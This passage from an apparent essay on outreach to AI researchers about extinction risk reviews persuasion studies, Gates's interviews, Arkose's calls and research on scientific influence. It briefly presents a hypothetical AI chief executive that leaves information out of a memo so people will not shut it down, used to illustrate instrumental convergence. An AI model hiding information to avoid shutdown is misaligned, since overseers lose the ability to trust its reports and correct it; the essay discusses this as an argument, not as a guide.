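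The researchers used a 2013 speech by Mark Lynas, an environmental activist who had helped lead the movement against genetically modified (GM) crops and then came to support them. They randomly assigned 727 American adults to watch one of three edited videos. In the first, Lynas only described the benefits of GM crops. In the second, he listed his old beliefs, called them myths and gave his new ones. The third added his explanation of how he had changed. He had been defending climate science while ignoring the science on GM crops, and noticing this led him to read more of the research.

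The table compares the two conversion videos with the first. Credibility and argument strength are on 7-point scales. Attitude is an average of five standardized questions, with a standard deviation of 0.75.

| Effect compared with plain advocacy | Conversion stated | Conversion explained |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the speaker | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| Perceived strength of the arguments | +0.28 | +0.28 |
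| Attitude, through argument strength | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Attitude, remaining direct effect | −0.06 | −0.02 |

Viewers of the conversion videos found the arguments stronger, but they didn't find Lynas clearly more credible. Explaining the change in detail had no measurable added effect. The direct effects were too small to distinguish from zero, and the total effect on attitude across all routes was small, about 0.1.

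The evidence that argument strength caused the change in attitude is also weaker than the table might suggest. Participants answered questions about their attitudes before they rated the arguments, so people who already liked GM crops may have rated the arguments more highly. The comparison was also less clear because 54% of viewers of the plain advocacy video said that Lynas had changed his mind, although the video didn't mention it.

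Both conversion videos also answered common objections to GM crops, while the first video didn't, so Lynas may have seemed more persuasive because he rebutted the other side. The experiment can't show that being a convert helped, because nobody in it saw a lifelong supporter of GM crops rebut the same "myths".

Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one speaker, one topic and one direction of change. Only 8% of participants said they knew a lot about GM crops. AI researchers know far more about their subject and would probably judge the arguments differently.

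If the finding does carry over, Bengio's essay should persuade more people than his signature, because it explains why he once wasn't worried and why he abandoned those reasons. Ng's reaction to the statement, which had respected names but no argument, fits this, but it is only one case. One direct test would be to show some machine learning researchers a video of Bengio answering his own former objections, and show others a video of Russell, who was worried long before ChatGPT, answering the same objections in the same words.

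## Conversations with researchers who are not famous

David Krueger argued for years with one famous supervisor. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, instead spoke with 97 AI researchers for an hour or less each in February and March 2022. Almost all were picked at random, and the conversations ended eight months before ChatGPT was released.

According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 of the 97 interviewees were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine learning conference. The other five came through recommendations and were mostly senior people who had already thought about alignment. For the first 11 interviews made public, Gates emailed the researchers without an introduction, paid those who took part, and spoke to them on Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes (Gates, 2022, *Transcripts of interviews with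 AI researchers*). Although Gates chose whom to invite at random, those who disliked the idea probably declined.

### Two arguments about an AI chief executive

Gates first asked when, if ever, AI would be able to do all current human jobs, including those of scientists and chief executives. Three-quarters of the researchers expected this to happen eventually, and 22% said it never would. Of those who expected it, 32% thought it would take less than 50 years and 40% thought 50 to 200 years.

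Gates then put two arguments to them. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. For example, someone might tell an AI acting as chief executive to maximize profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Researchers don't know how to express all of that as a mathematical objective, so the AI may pursue something slightly different.

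The second argument was instrumental convergence. In Gates's example, the AI chief executive needs approval from people who want a one-page memo, so it can leave out information that might make them shut it down.

The most common objections to the second argument were that nobody would design the objective that way and that people, or other AI systems, would be watching. LeCun had given Russell much the same answers in 2019. It isn't clear from the interviews whether these researchers got them from LeCun or thought of them independently. Researchers objected to the first argument by saying that ordinary development would solve the problem, that testing would catch it, or that perfect alignment wasn't necessary. Some pointed out that humans have alignment problems too. Seventeen people worried more about misuse of AI than about misalignment, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more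 dangerous.

### What changed

The table gives the main results. The last column shows what the share would be if everyone who didn't answer, or whom Gates didn't ask, had said no.

| Result | Number | Share of those who answered | Share of all 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the alignment argument at some point | 55 of 95 | 58% | 57% |
| Accepted the instrumental argument at some point | 55 of 91 | 60% | 57% |
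| Changed their mind about something during the interview | 24 of 58 | 41% | 25% |
| Potentially interested in alignment research | 13 of 55 | 24% | 13% |
| Reported a lasting effect on beliefs 5 to 6 months later | 42 of 82 | 51% | 43% |
| Reported a new action at work 5 to 6 months later | 12 of 82 | 15% | 12% |

The first two rows overstate agreement because Gates's team counted anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it. Fifty-eight people called the alignment argument invalid at some point in the interview, so at least 18 of them must have called it both valid and invalid.

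The third and fourth rows leave out many people who would probably have said no. Gates tended not to ask people whether they had changed their minds if they seemed frustrated or unlikely to have done so, and explicitly asked everyone else only in later interviews. Gates also tended not to ask about alignment research if a person had rejected the arguments or thought human-level AI would never arrive. The true shares are probably between the last two columns.

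The follow-up had a much better response, with 82 replies from the 86 researchers Gates emailed in July 2022. She left out the 11 who had agreed in advance to share their transcripts. But the question asked about "a lasting effect on your beliefs", so a researcher who came away surer that alignment is easy could truthfully have answered yes. Among those who had accepted the alignment argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with 60% of the rest. Seven of the 19 people who had said during the interview that they hadn't changed their mind also reported one. The question seems to have measured whether the conversation was memorable as much as whether it was persuasive.

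The 12 new actions are more useful evidence because they concern behaviour, but the researchers reported these actions themselves, to a friendly interviewer who knew their names, and nobody checked them. There was also no control group. A fairer test would invite twice as many people, interview a random half, and later ask both halves what they believed and what they were working on.

People's stated interest in alignment research was a poor guide to what they did next. Of the 13 who were potentially interested, 11 answered the follow-up and none reported a new action, whereas a quarter of those who had said no did. If the interested people had acted at the same rate, the chance of seeing none would have been about 4%. Gates looked at dozens of such comparisons, so one odd result isn't very surprising. Still, organisers who count expressions of interest as success may be counting people who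 were only being polite.

Gates's conversations with 97 people took between 65 and 97 hours in total. The median skeptic in the forecasting project spent 80 hours on it and barely changed their view. Finding participants and preparing for the conversations adds a lot to Gates's total, and the two projects measured different things, but having a modest effect on many people can take less time than a serious attempt to persuade one.

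### A survey taken before and after

Gates asked people to remember whether their views had changed. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) instead asked the same questions before and after a public event. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard in March 2026. He then spent about 35 minutes answering questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. The audience also had time to ask questions.

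Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 filled in both surveys. Each chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, and the mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

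| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' answers changed most, and the only experts who changed theirs became less worried. But there were only two of these experts, and both were self-described. People also rated their prior familiarity after the event, so those Soares had impressed may have decided they hadn't known much before.

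This was a sympathetic audience. Its median estimate before the event was 50%, compared with the 5% that the median machine learning researcher had given in 2023, and only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk. The second survey came immediately afterwards, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to agree, though the answers were anonymous.

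The pattern by familiarity does match one finding in Gates's data, that almost all of the 12 researchers who took a new action at work had never heard of alignment. Newcomers may respond more because they have the most to learn, but they also haven't yet heard the best counterarguments, so someone who changes their mind after one talk may change it back after hearing LeCun.

### Seniority and other traits

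If established researchers are much harder to persuade, outreach should concentrate on students. After the interviews, Gates had the impression that older people with established careers have more formal models of the world and resist change more, so persuading them takes a longer dialogue (*Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*).

Gates's later analysis offers little support for this. Neither age nor working in industry rather than a university was clearly related to whether people accepted the two arguments. Those who accepted both tended to have a higher h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has written. They also tended to work at better-ranked universities, with a correlation of 0.37 among 67 academics. Senior researchers were more likely to have already heard of alignment.

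These correlations are also weak evidence, because Gates tested many and did not correct for those that would appear by chance. The five recommended researchers, who were generally senior and had thought unusually hard about alignment, may also have raised the average h-index of those who agreed.

The impression and the analysis may both be right, because people can accept an argument in an interview without being moved by it, and a senior researcher may have accepted it years earlier. Nothing Gates knew about people's views on timelines or the two arguments predicted whether they would report a lasting effect. The best predictor was whether they had said they changed their mind during the interview, which doesn't help decide whom to invite.

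A researcher's field mattered more, though Gates warned that these results were chaotic. Specialists in reinforcement learning and statistical inference were more receptive, and computer vision specialists were less so. Reinforcement learning researchers already work with agents that pursue rewards, so the arguments may need less explanation.

Gates also concluded that expecting human-level AI is close to a precondition for worrying about it. None of the 21 people who consistently said it would never arrive showed interest in alignment research, but Gates had asked only about five of them whether they were interested. More encouragingly for outreach, nine of the 30 people who said at some point that it would never arrive also gave a date for it. Gates checked four of these cases, and in each the person gave the date after saying "never".

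Marius Hobbhahn's experience was similar to Gates's first impression. As a doctoral student in machine learning at Tübingen, Hobbhahn discussed AI safety with between 100 and 200 academics, most of them doctoral students. Bachelor's and master's students were often the most receptive, while postdocs and professors were the most dismissive. Hobbhahn thought their standing might depend on their current field, or that years of seeing AI fall short of what was promised might have made them wary. They may also have found it easier to dismiss a student than a colleague. However, Hobbhahn had spoken to only a handful of professors, and some were intrigued.

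Neither set of conversations is good evidence about LeCun or Ng, because seniority isn't the same as public commitment.

### What researchers will listen to

Gates and Collin Burns also ran a small pilot to find out which introductions to AI safety appealed to researchers. Twenty-eight randomly selected authors from three leading machine learning conferences rated eight readings and talks from 1 to 7 for how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

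A set of essays by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt came first overall. Talks and essays by Gates, Sam Bowman, John Schulman and Stuart Russell did fairly well. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard and Joe Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI came last, although both were popular with people who already worried about the risk. The researchers who rated these preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers. They wanted empirical evidence and complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

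The pilot didn't measure whether any reading changed what people thought about extinction. A commenter pointed out that the favourites also put less emphasis on that risk, so people might have liked them because there was less to disagree with. The same 28 people went through all eight readings in a set order, which could have affected the later ratings. Gates also wrote one of the most popular readings.

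Hobbhahn learned much the same lesson from talking with academics. They took him less seriously when he began with extinction, and became more interested when he began with a technical problem, such as how to keep a powerful system under control or understand what happens inside it. They tended to ignore blog posts but would read a paper. He also stopped trying to convince people and began explaining why some researchers worried, which made it easier for him to take criticism seriously. Several academics pointed him to existing work he hadn't known about.

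Hobbhahn found that this approach got people interested, but even those who agreed that the problem was serious rarely changed their research. Many preferred to describe their current topic in terms of safety. He understood the career reasons for this but advised pointing it out politely. A gentle, technical introduction makes this relabelling easier, because almost any work on reliability can be called safety research. Counting papers or people "in safety" would therefore exaggerate what the outreach achieved.

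Hobbhahn thought it still mattered whether other academics in the field found the subject reasonable, because they review papers, award grants and teach. He also knew of people who had entered AI safety after talking to him, though he didn't say how many.

In Gates's interviews, the researchers interested in alignment mostly said they needed to learn more or needed a specific question to work on. Gates recommended offering people problems close to their existing research rather than asking them to change direction completely. Those who weren't interested often said that alignment wasn't their problem or that they lacked the right skills, and some wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems.

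### From interviews to a service

Gates later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that offered experienced machine learning researchers and engineers one call each. The calls averaged 37 minutes and covered the risks, research related to the person's own work, and ways to get involved. Arkose spoke to 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025. About half gave feedback immediately afterwards, and 78% of those said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. If the call made no difference to anyone who didn't respond, the share among everyone Arkose spoke to was about 41%.

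At an earlier stage, after 223 calls, the most common answer, given by 42 people, was that the call had brought their involvement forward by one to three months. Three people said the call had changed their career direction too much to put a number on it. Arkose regarded one to three months as "a great outcome" for a senior researcher. This is a much smaller claim than having persuaded someone, because people who gave this answer were, by their own account, going to get involved anyway.

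After its first 223 calls, Arkose had only 12 replies to the form it sends six months after a call. Five people had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. Many of the calls were too recent for the form, so the total may have been higher. The break-even comparison assumed, for illustration, that one conversation in ten moves someone. Gates's 15% is close to that, but the three people known to have done new research are only about 1% of the 223 callers.

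Arkose put its cost at about $25,000 a month, or $1,000 a call, including its website and other help. It probably spent more per call in the past. It received $683,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in mid-2023, which it expected to last until mid-2025, and another $10,000 later. If it spent all of this on the 311 calls, it spent about $2,200 per call, or $5,500 for each person who reported being accelerated. That would be expensive if most of them only applied for a job two months early, but cheap if even a few became productive safety researchers.

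Finding people to talk to became harder. Arkose sent between 200 and 500 invitations a week, and 2.3% of recipients responded. The rate fell from 2.9% to 1.7% after Gates handed over to a new director, Victoria Brook. Arkose thought this was partly because it had already invited the people most likely to respond, and partly because Brook worked from Britain and could offer Americans fewer convenient times. The proportion of participants who found the call useful hardly changed, which suggests that the service didn't depend on Gates.

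In 2025 Arkose asked for $200,000 to continue for another year, which it said would pay for 300 to 800 more calls. Several funders said it fell just short of their standard, and Arkose announced that it was closing. It said funders had told it very little about why they turned it down, but guessed they might fear that bad outreach would put senior researchers off the subject. Byrnes had given a similar warning about researchers who hear a poor version of the argument first. The closure means that funders who had seen the feedback preferred to spend their money elsewhere, but it doesn't show that calls fail.

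Gates had by then joined FAR.AI, a nonprofit that runs alignment workshops for researchers, and helped lead two of them, as *2024 Year in Review* (2024) reports. The first workshop, in February 2023, brought 80 leading machine learning researchers to San Francisco, according to *San Francisco Alignment Workshop*. *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports that more than 150 researchers attended the Singapore workshop in April 2025, where Bengio gave the opening talk. More than 200 people, including policymakers, attended the London workshop in March 2026. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* describes its programme. Another workshop followed in Seoul that July.

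Growing attendance might mean that more researchers take the risk seriously, or that the field has grown. FAR.AI's *Events* page describes the workshops' effects in general terms, such as uniting experts and advancing research. Its testimonials come from people like Bengio and Anca Dragan, who directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and neither needed persuading. Such people could still find a workshop valuable, but only surveys of newcomers before and after it would show whether it had recruited anyone.

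*My First AI Safety Workshop* is a newcomer's account of the London meeting. The writer found senior people more willing to talk than expected, and thought the selective admissions helped because everyone there had already passed a certain bar. Selectivity therefore helps interested people find colleagues at a workshop, but it makes the workshop less effective at reaching people who have never considered the question.

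Other programmes aim at people earlier in their careers. *Field Building*, a page from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which published the 2023 statement on extinction, lists workshops, competitions, fellowships and online teaching materials. Some graduates of such programmes later used Arkose, which took referrals from MATS, a research training programme, and from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The same student may therefore appear in several organisations' success figures, so adding those figures together could count one career more than once.

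Arkose's experience is also relevant to Riggs's hope that the safety field could absorb many newcomers. Arkose told funders that the field was short of experienced researchers, but also that many of the jobs and grants it recommended were already very competitive. It preferred people who could lead research, or academics who could do safety work in their existing posts. Persuading another hundred students may achieve little if nobody can supervise them.

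### Objections from the people approached

Some researchers resent outreach. In a forum discussion about how to approach AI researchers, one replied, "please don't waste my valuable time and the time of my colleagues". This researcher thought bugs in AI systems were an ordinary engineering problem and that only weak theoretical arguments connected them to extinction. They wanted people who worried about extinction to learn the field and produce repeatable experiments before writing to anyone. They also complained that the safety movement was drawing talented people away from useful work, which is a real loss if the risk is as small as they believed.

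The request for experiments was reasonable, and the readers in Gates's pilot made it too. As for wasted time, 95% of the interviewees whom Gates contacted months later replied, which suggests that few regretted taking part. But those who objected most would never have agreed to an interview. About 98% of the people Arkose emailed didn't respond, and we can't tell from its feedback whether the messages annoyed them. A short email is a small burden on one person, but if dozens of groups email the same few thousand authors, they could damage the subject's reputation among people who have never heard a good version of the argument.

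Arkose's calls only partly support others' suspicion that people doing outreach find those who already agree and then take credit for their views. Arkose sent its cold emails to authors it thought most likely to benefit, and the 38% of calls that came from other sources were mostly with people who knew more about AI safety. But it judged that 46% of those who came through cold email had no prior knowledge of the subject, and that another 25% had heard only vague arguments. By that estimate, at least 28% of all its calls introduced the subject to someone who knew nothing about it. Gates's sample was even less selected, and about 40 of the 97 people in it never accepted the alignment argument.

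Selection matters less to a recruiter than to someone measuring persuasion. If one researcher in 50 is ready to work on alignment and only needs to hear about it, finding that person is worthwhile even if the other 49 ignore the message. But because of the selection, Arkose's 78% can't be applied to the whole field.

Junior researchers are the easiest to influence and have the most to lose. The students Hobbhahn met knew that working on safety could make it harder to publish, and that other academics might not take them seriously. An outreach worker who persuades a student to change topic doesn't share those risks. A student may also find it hard to refuse someone who controls a fellowship or a reference, so a supervisor who worries about extinction has the same kind of power as one who ridicules the worry.

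Gates warned members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good, against treating researchers as "a crowd of young, influenceable proto-EAs". Gates thought people with different values would need different conversations, and that a good relationship made people more open regardless of the quality of the argument. That is useful advice for an interviewer, but it also means a student may come to agree because they like the interviewer. Hobbhahn tends to explain without pressing for a decision, which gives students more room to disagree. Telling students plainly about the career risks would help them decide whether to take those risks.

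Students can also influence their teachers. Gates noted that faculty often say their graduate students guide their research, and therefore suggested students as possible interviewers. Persuading a teacher can take a lot of patience, as Krueger's long argument with Bengio shows.

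## Whether researchers follow their field's leading figures

The case for approaching famous researchers depends on leading figures influencing thousands of followers. In the break-even comparison, this influence is *f*, the share of followers who change their minds when the skeptic does. Nobody has measured *f* among AI researchers. Economists and sociologists have studied similar questions in other sciences, where decades of publications show who took up an idea and when.

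### The deaths of star scientists

Scientists who work closely with a famous colleague tend to study similar things, but that doesn't show they are following the colleague. The colleague's death provides better evidence, because it removes them at a time that usually has little to do with the state of the field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still active in research.

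The comparison had four steps:

1. For each star, the economists took the papers from the last five years of life on which the star was the last author, which in the life sciences usually means the head of the laboratory.
2. They used a tool from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to find other papers on the same narrow topic. The tool compares words and subject keywords and ignores who cited or worked with whom. A 1998 paper on yeast from Ira Herskowitz's laboratory, for example, had 72 related papers. Each such group counted as a subfield.
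3. They matched the star's papers to papers from the same journal and year by living stars of similar age. The matched papers also had similar numbers of authors and citations.
4. They measured how output changed after the death in the star's subfields and, over the same years, in the matched ones.

This produced 3,076 subfields that lost a star and 31,142 that didn't. By the year of the death, subfields in the two groups had accumulated an average of 76 and 77 papers.

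For each outcome, a statistical model estimates a number *b*, where a star's death multiplies the expected number of papers by *e*^*b*. For collaborators, meaning anyone who had ever written a paper with the star, *b* was −0.232, so their output fell by 20.7% (*e*^−0.232 is 0.793). The table leaves out the star's own papers, and its ranges are based on the published standard errors.

| Papers in the subfield | Change after the death | 95% range |
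|---|---|---|
| By all authors | +5.2% | −0.6% to +11% |
| By collaborators | −20.7% | −29% to −11% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% | +2.5% to +15% |
| By everyone else, among the most-cited 1% | +38% | +17% to +61% |

Increases here are measured against the matched subfields, not against earlier years. Work on these topics typically peaked about two years before the star's death and then declined, and the matched subfields, whose stars lived, followed the same pattern. If outsiders' papers fell from 10 a year to 8 in a matched subfield, an 8.6% increase would mean they fell from 10 to about 8.7 in the subfield that lost its star.

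Most of the additional papers came from people new to the subfield, not from the star's old competitors. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on more recent research from outside it, and they mostly didn't build on the star's papers. Their total output didn't rise, so they had apparently moved from other topics.

The decline among collaborators suggests that a leading scientist strongly affects what close colleagues work on, but it is weaker evidence about what they believe. A colleague who loses access to the scientist's ideas, equipment and grants may publish less on the subject while still agreeing with the scientist.

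A death also differs from a change of mind. If LeCun came to fear that AI could cause human extinction, he could still hire people and argue for his new position, which might change more followers' minds than his absence would. But other skeptics could go on quoting his old talks and articles.

A star researcher's colleagues don't necessarily work closely with the star for long. *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network* reports that most scientific collaborations are short, and that the networks of a star's collaborators developed in much the same way whether or not the star had suddenly died.

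### How eminence keeps newcomers out

Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging someone so eminent was enough to put outsiders off. Outsiders' papers rose by about 13% after the death of a star with an above-median number of citations, but by only about 4%, which could be chance, after the death of a less-cited star. The stars had not kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 had sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and another three had edited journals.

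The star's circle may continue to discourage newcomers. The next table covers only the more-cited stars and splits their subfields at the median of each characteristic.

| Characteristic of the subfield | Outsiders' papers, below median | Outsiders' papers, above median |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of topics | +22% | +7% |
| Tendency of authors to work in closed groups | +14% | +7% |
| Star's collaborators on NIH panels | +14% | −8% |
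| Collaborators' share of NIH funding | +19% | +9% |

Outsiders entered more readily where the star's collaborators had less power and the subfield was less tightly knit. Azoulay and colleagues treat this as suggestive, because several of the differences could be due to chance and close-knit subfields may differ from others in many ways. They also decline to call these barriers to entry harmful, since a young field may benefit from keeping some people out while it builds on shared assumptions and methods.

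This lends some support to the trickle-down argument, since LeCun could keep students away from the subject of extinction without rejecting papers or blocking grants. Persuading a skeptic could free some students to work on the subject even if their own beliefs didn't change, unless the skeptic's colleagues kept ridiculing it.

However, the stars in this study discouraged people from entering the stars' own subjects. Extinction risk isn't LeCun's research subject, and the study doesn't estimate how much a star deters work on a neighbouring topic he disparages. The closer parallel may be the alignment field's own prominent figures, whose presence might discourage newcomers with different ideas.

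### Planck's principle

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth doesn't win by converting its opponents, but because they eventually die and "a new generation grows up that is familiar with it". The economist Paul Samuelson coined the shorter version often credited to Planck, that science advances one funeral at a time. If Planck was right, outreach to entrenched skeptics is mostly wasted effort.

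Planck's own career is a poor example. His thesis on heat went from rejection to general acceptance in little more than ten years, far less than a generation. Wilhelm Ostwald, one of his leading opponents, was only five years older than he was, while Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped win people over, was 14 years older.

In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the principle on British scientists' response to Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published in 1859. Among the great majority who had accepted evolution by 1869, a scientist's age in 1859 was unrelated to how quickly they accepted it. The minority who held out after 1869 were, on average, almost ten years older than the others. Age helped predict who would be among the last opponents, but evolution became widely accepted without a generation of scientists having to die first.

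The sociologist Peter Messeri found that geology fit Planck's principle even less well. He used the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to determine when they accepted that the earth's crust moves, the idea behind plate tectonics. Those who accepted it by 1963, when most geologists still thought it absurd, were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who hadn't. Younger scientists converted faster only after 1966, when discoveries about the seafloor and earthquakes had begun to make the theory respectable.

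Messeri's explanation was that supporting a disreputable idea can damage a career, and senior scientists are better placed to take that risk. Once the idea is respectable, openness to new ideas matters more than career security, and younger scientists accept it faster. Similarly, in eighteenth-century chemistry, the first converts to Lavoisier's oxygen theory were middle-aged men close to him, and younger chemists became quicker to accept it only after 1785.

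This fits Hinton, who was 75 when he left Google to speak freely, and the students who told Hobbhahn that safety work could make it harder to publish. It also suggests that the best audience changes as a subject becomes respectable, which for extinction risk began around 2023. Established researchers may be better placed to take up a taboo subject in public, but students become the better prospect as the taboo fades.

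But evolution, plate tectonics and oxygen all turned out to be right. Historians have less reason to study ideas that senior scientists were right to resist, and a scientist who rejects a false theory looks just like one of Planck's opponents until the theory fails. These cases show how quickly scientists of different ages accept a good idea once the evidence is strong, but not whether extinction risk is such an idea.

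The philosopher Brad Wray called Planck's principle "a myth" in 2023, as quoted in Hektoen International, a journal of medicine and the humanities. Azoulay and colleagues accept that earlier tests found little support for it during scientific revolutions, when the evidence becomes too strong to ignore, but they think it describes ordinary research better. Even there, most of the effect they found came from star scientists who died relatively young, and the deaths of older stars made little measurable difference.

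Eminence may therefore be a larger obstacle than age. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of the deep learning revolution, likewise argues that established figures' position and influence often explain resistance better than age alone. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio were among the challengers in that revolution.

### Recent evidence on age

In May 2026, *Science* published a much larger study of how scientists' work changes with age. It covered the output of more than 12 million scientists between 1960 and 2020, according to Nautilus' *Is This Why Science Advances One Funeral at a Time?* (2026). As scientists aged, they became better at connecting existing ideas in new ways but produced less work that changed a field's direction. The researchers call this a "nostalgia effect", according to Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news site. An earlier analysis by the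 same team found that scientists also become more likely to criticize emerging work as they age, but that collaborating with young scientists slows the change.

The new study revises the picture from 1978 but doesn't contradict it, because it concerns the ideas scientists produce. Scientists can stop producing disruptive ideas and still accept other people's, as many of Darwin's older contemporaries did, and outreach depends on that acceptance.

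Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019), in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, come closer to measuring acceptance. They analyzed the text of 20 million biomedical papers and found that younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas, and that papers with a young first author and a more experienced last author were especially likely to do so. An interested student and a willing supervisor may therefore achieve more together than alone, and outreach that reaches only one of them may accomplish little.

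### A threshold model of influence

Both strategies also make assumptions about how a view spreads once a few people hold it. In a threshold model, each person adopts a view when a large enough share of their contacts have adopted it. In *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, Watts and Dodds (2007) used computer simulations of personal influence to examine the "influentials hypothesis", the belief that a small minority of unusually influential people is important in forming public opinion. Under most of the conditions they tried, large cascades of influence depended on a critical mass of easily influenced people rather than on influential ones, though they didn't rule out that influential people can matter.

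For example, in a small invented network, a leader knows six researchers, A to F, who sit around a circular table. Each researcher knows the leader and the two people sitting next to them, so each has three contacts. The leader adopts the new view once half of the researchers hold it.

Suppose first that the researchers are easy to persuade, and each needs only one convert among their three contacts. If someone persuades A, the view spreads as follows:

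1. B and F sit next to A, so they adopt the view. The leader, with one convert among six contacts, does not.
2. A, B and F now make up half of the leader's contacts, so the leader adopts the view. C and E adopt it too, because they sit next to B and F.
3. D, the last one left, adopts it.

Persuading the leader first would have converted everyone in one step instead of three. The leader saves time but isn't necessary.

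Now suppose the researchers are harder to persuade, and each adopts the view only when at least half of their three contacts hold it, which means two. The table shows how far the view spreads from different starting points.

| Persuaded first | Researchers easy to persuade | Researchers hard to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Leader only | everyone | nobody else |
| A only | everyone | nobody else |
| A and B, in neighbouring seats | everyone | nobody else |
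| A and C, with B between them | everyone | everyone |
| Leader and A | everyone | everyone |

In the last column, the leader's conversion moves nobody if it comes first and everybody if A has already changed. Conversations with followers can therefore raise *f* before a famous skeptic changes position, whereas the break-even comparison assumed that *f* was a fixed property of the skeptic.

In some networks, outreach has to persuade the leader. If the six researchers don't know one another and hear about the subject only from the leader, persuading A wins over no one else, while persuading the leader wins over all six. The leader's opinion may also count for more than a colleague's. If the hard-to-persuade researchers give it twice as much weight, it accounts for half of the total for each of them, and persuading the leader is enough to persuade everyone. The case for targeting famous researchers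 is strongest where followers defer heavily to one person and rarely discuss the subject among themselves.

If the leader is an entrenched skeptic who never changes position, A can still convert the other five researchers when they are easily persuaded. When they are harder to persuade, A and C would convert only B, and someone would have to persuade A, C and E separately to reach the whole table.

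The sociologist Damon Centola argues that well-connected people tend to be slow to adopt contested ideas. They hear news early because it takes only one contact to pass it on. But a person deciding whether to support a disputed view also notices how many of their contacts reject it. Someone who waits until a fifth of their contacts agree needs one convert if they have five contacts, but 100 if they have 500. Centola therefore recommends starting with clusters of less prominent people who can reinforce one another.

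The early converts in geology seem to count against this, although a long career doesn't necessarily mean many contacts. Bengio is a clearer exception. He was one of the best-connected researchers in AI, and he changed his mind mainly because of what the new systems could do, not because enough colleagues had changed theirs. Threshold models leave out that kind of evidence. They also treat true and false beliefs alike, so a view doesn't become more credible by spreading through a laboratory as these models describe.

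Even if well-connected people are slow to adopt an idea, they may spread it further. Cheng and Weinberg (2024), in *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative*, traced the adoption of new ideas in biomedical research. Among researchers close to the innovator in the network, young innovators' ideas did best, because their contacts were also young and more open to new ideas. Among more distant researchers, mid-career innovators' ideas did best, because those innovators were more central in the network. This suggests that a student may be better at persuading nearby students, while a professor may be better at reaching other universities.

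### Influence or selection

If a skeptic's students share the skeptic's opinions, the skeptic may have persuaded them. The students may also have chosen a supervisor they already agreed with, which social scientists call selection. Or the whole group may have seen the same evidence and drawn the same conclusion.

Students' views can closely resemble their supervisors' simply because students choose supervisors who already agree with them. Suppose 100 students worry about extinction and another 100 don't. They choose between two supervisors, one worried and one skeptical, and 80 students from each group pick the supervisor who agrees with them. The worried supervisor's students are then 80% worried, compared with 20% of the skeptic's, though neither supervisor has changed anyone's mind. If the skeptic later converted, *f* could still be zero.

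The star deaths largely avoid this problem because colleagues had no control over when the star died. A long illness might give a star time to prepare successors, but Azoulay and colleagues found that the main results also held for the 185 scientists who died suddenly.

Bengio's change of mind in 2023 offers a similar opportunity in AI. Students who joined his group before then couldn't have chosen him because of a fear he hadn't yet expressed. Someone could compare them with students in similar groups whose supervisors remained unconcerned. Both sets of students saw ChatGPT and GPT-4, so a larger change among Bengio's would suggest that he influenced them. The comparison would need a record of the students' earlier opinions, and their answers would have to be anonymous because students may say what their supervisor wants to hear. It would also have to account for students like Krueger, who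 were worried before Bengio was.

A famous convert can still be valuable without persuading anyone. Students who already worry about extinction might join the convert's laboratory, where they would have a supervisor willing to let them work on it, and the amount of safety research would rise. A survey of the new students would make the convert look very persuasive, even though this would be a selection effect, since the students were worried before they joined.

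### Whom to approach, and in what order

The study of star scientists suggests that a leading figure affects close colleagues most directly. If a converted skeptic changed the minds of a fifth of 100 close colleagues, roughly the proportion by which collaborators' output fell, and none of the other 1,900 followers, *f* would be 1%. In the break-even comparison, that value raised the required chance of persuading the skeptic to 30%. The one-fifth figure is only a guess, since beliefs may not move as much as publications did. The calculation also leaves out any outsiders who would take up the subject once an eminent opponent stopped dismissing it.

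The small network suggests that outreach to followers would work better if it concentrated on people who know one another. Gates selected interviewees at random, so most of them probably had no colleague who had heard the same arguments. Holding 60 conversations in a few laboratories might persuade more people than spreading them across many universities, because those who were persuaded could reinforce one another's views. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning laboratories to receive either several conversations or one.

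The same reasoning favours talking to a skeptic's students and colleagues before talking to the skeptic. If the skeptic later changes position, the students and colleagues will be readier to follow, and if not, they may still persuade one another. However, the students would bear most of the risk.

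## LeCun and the researchers around him since 2023

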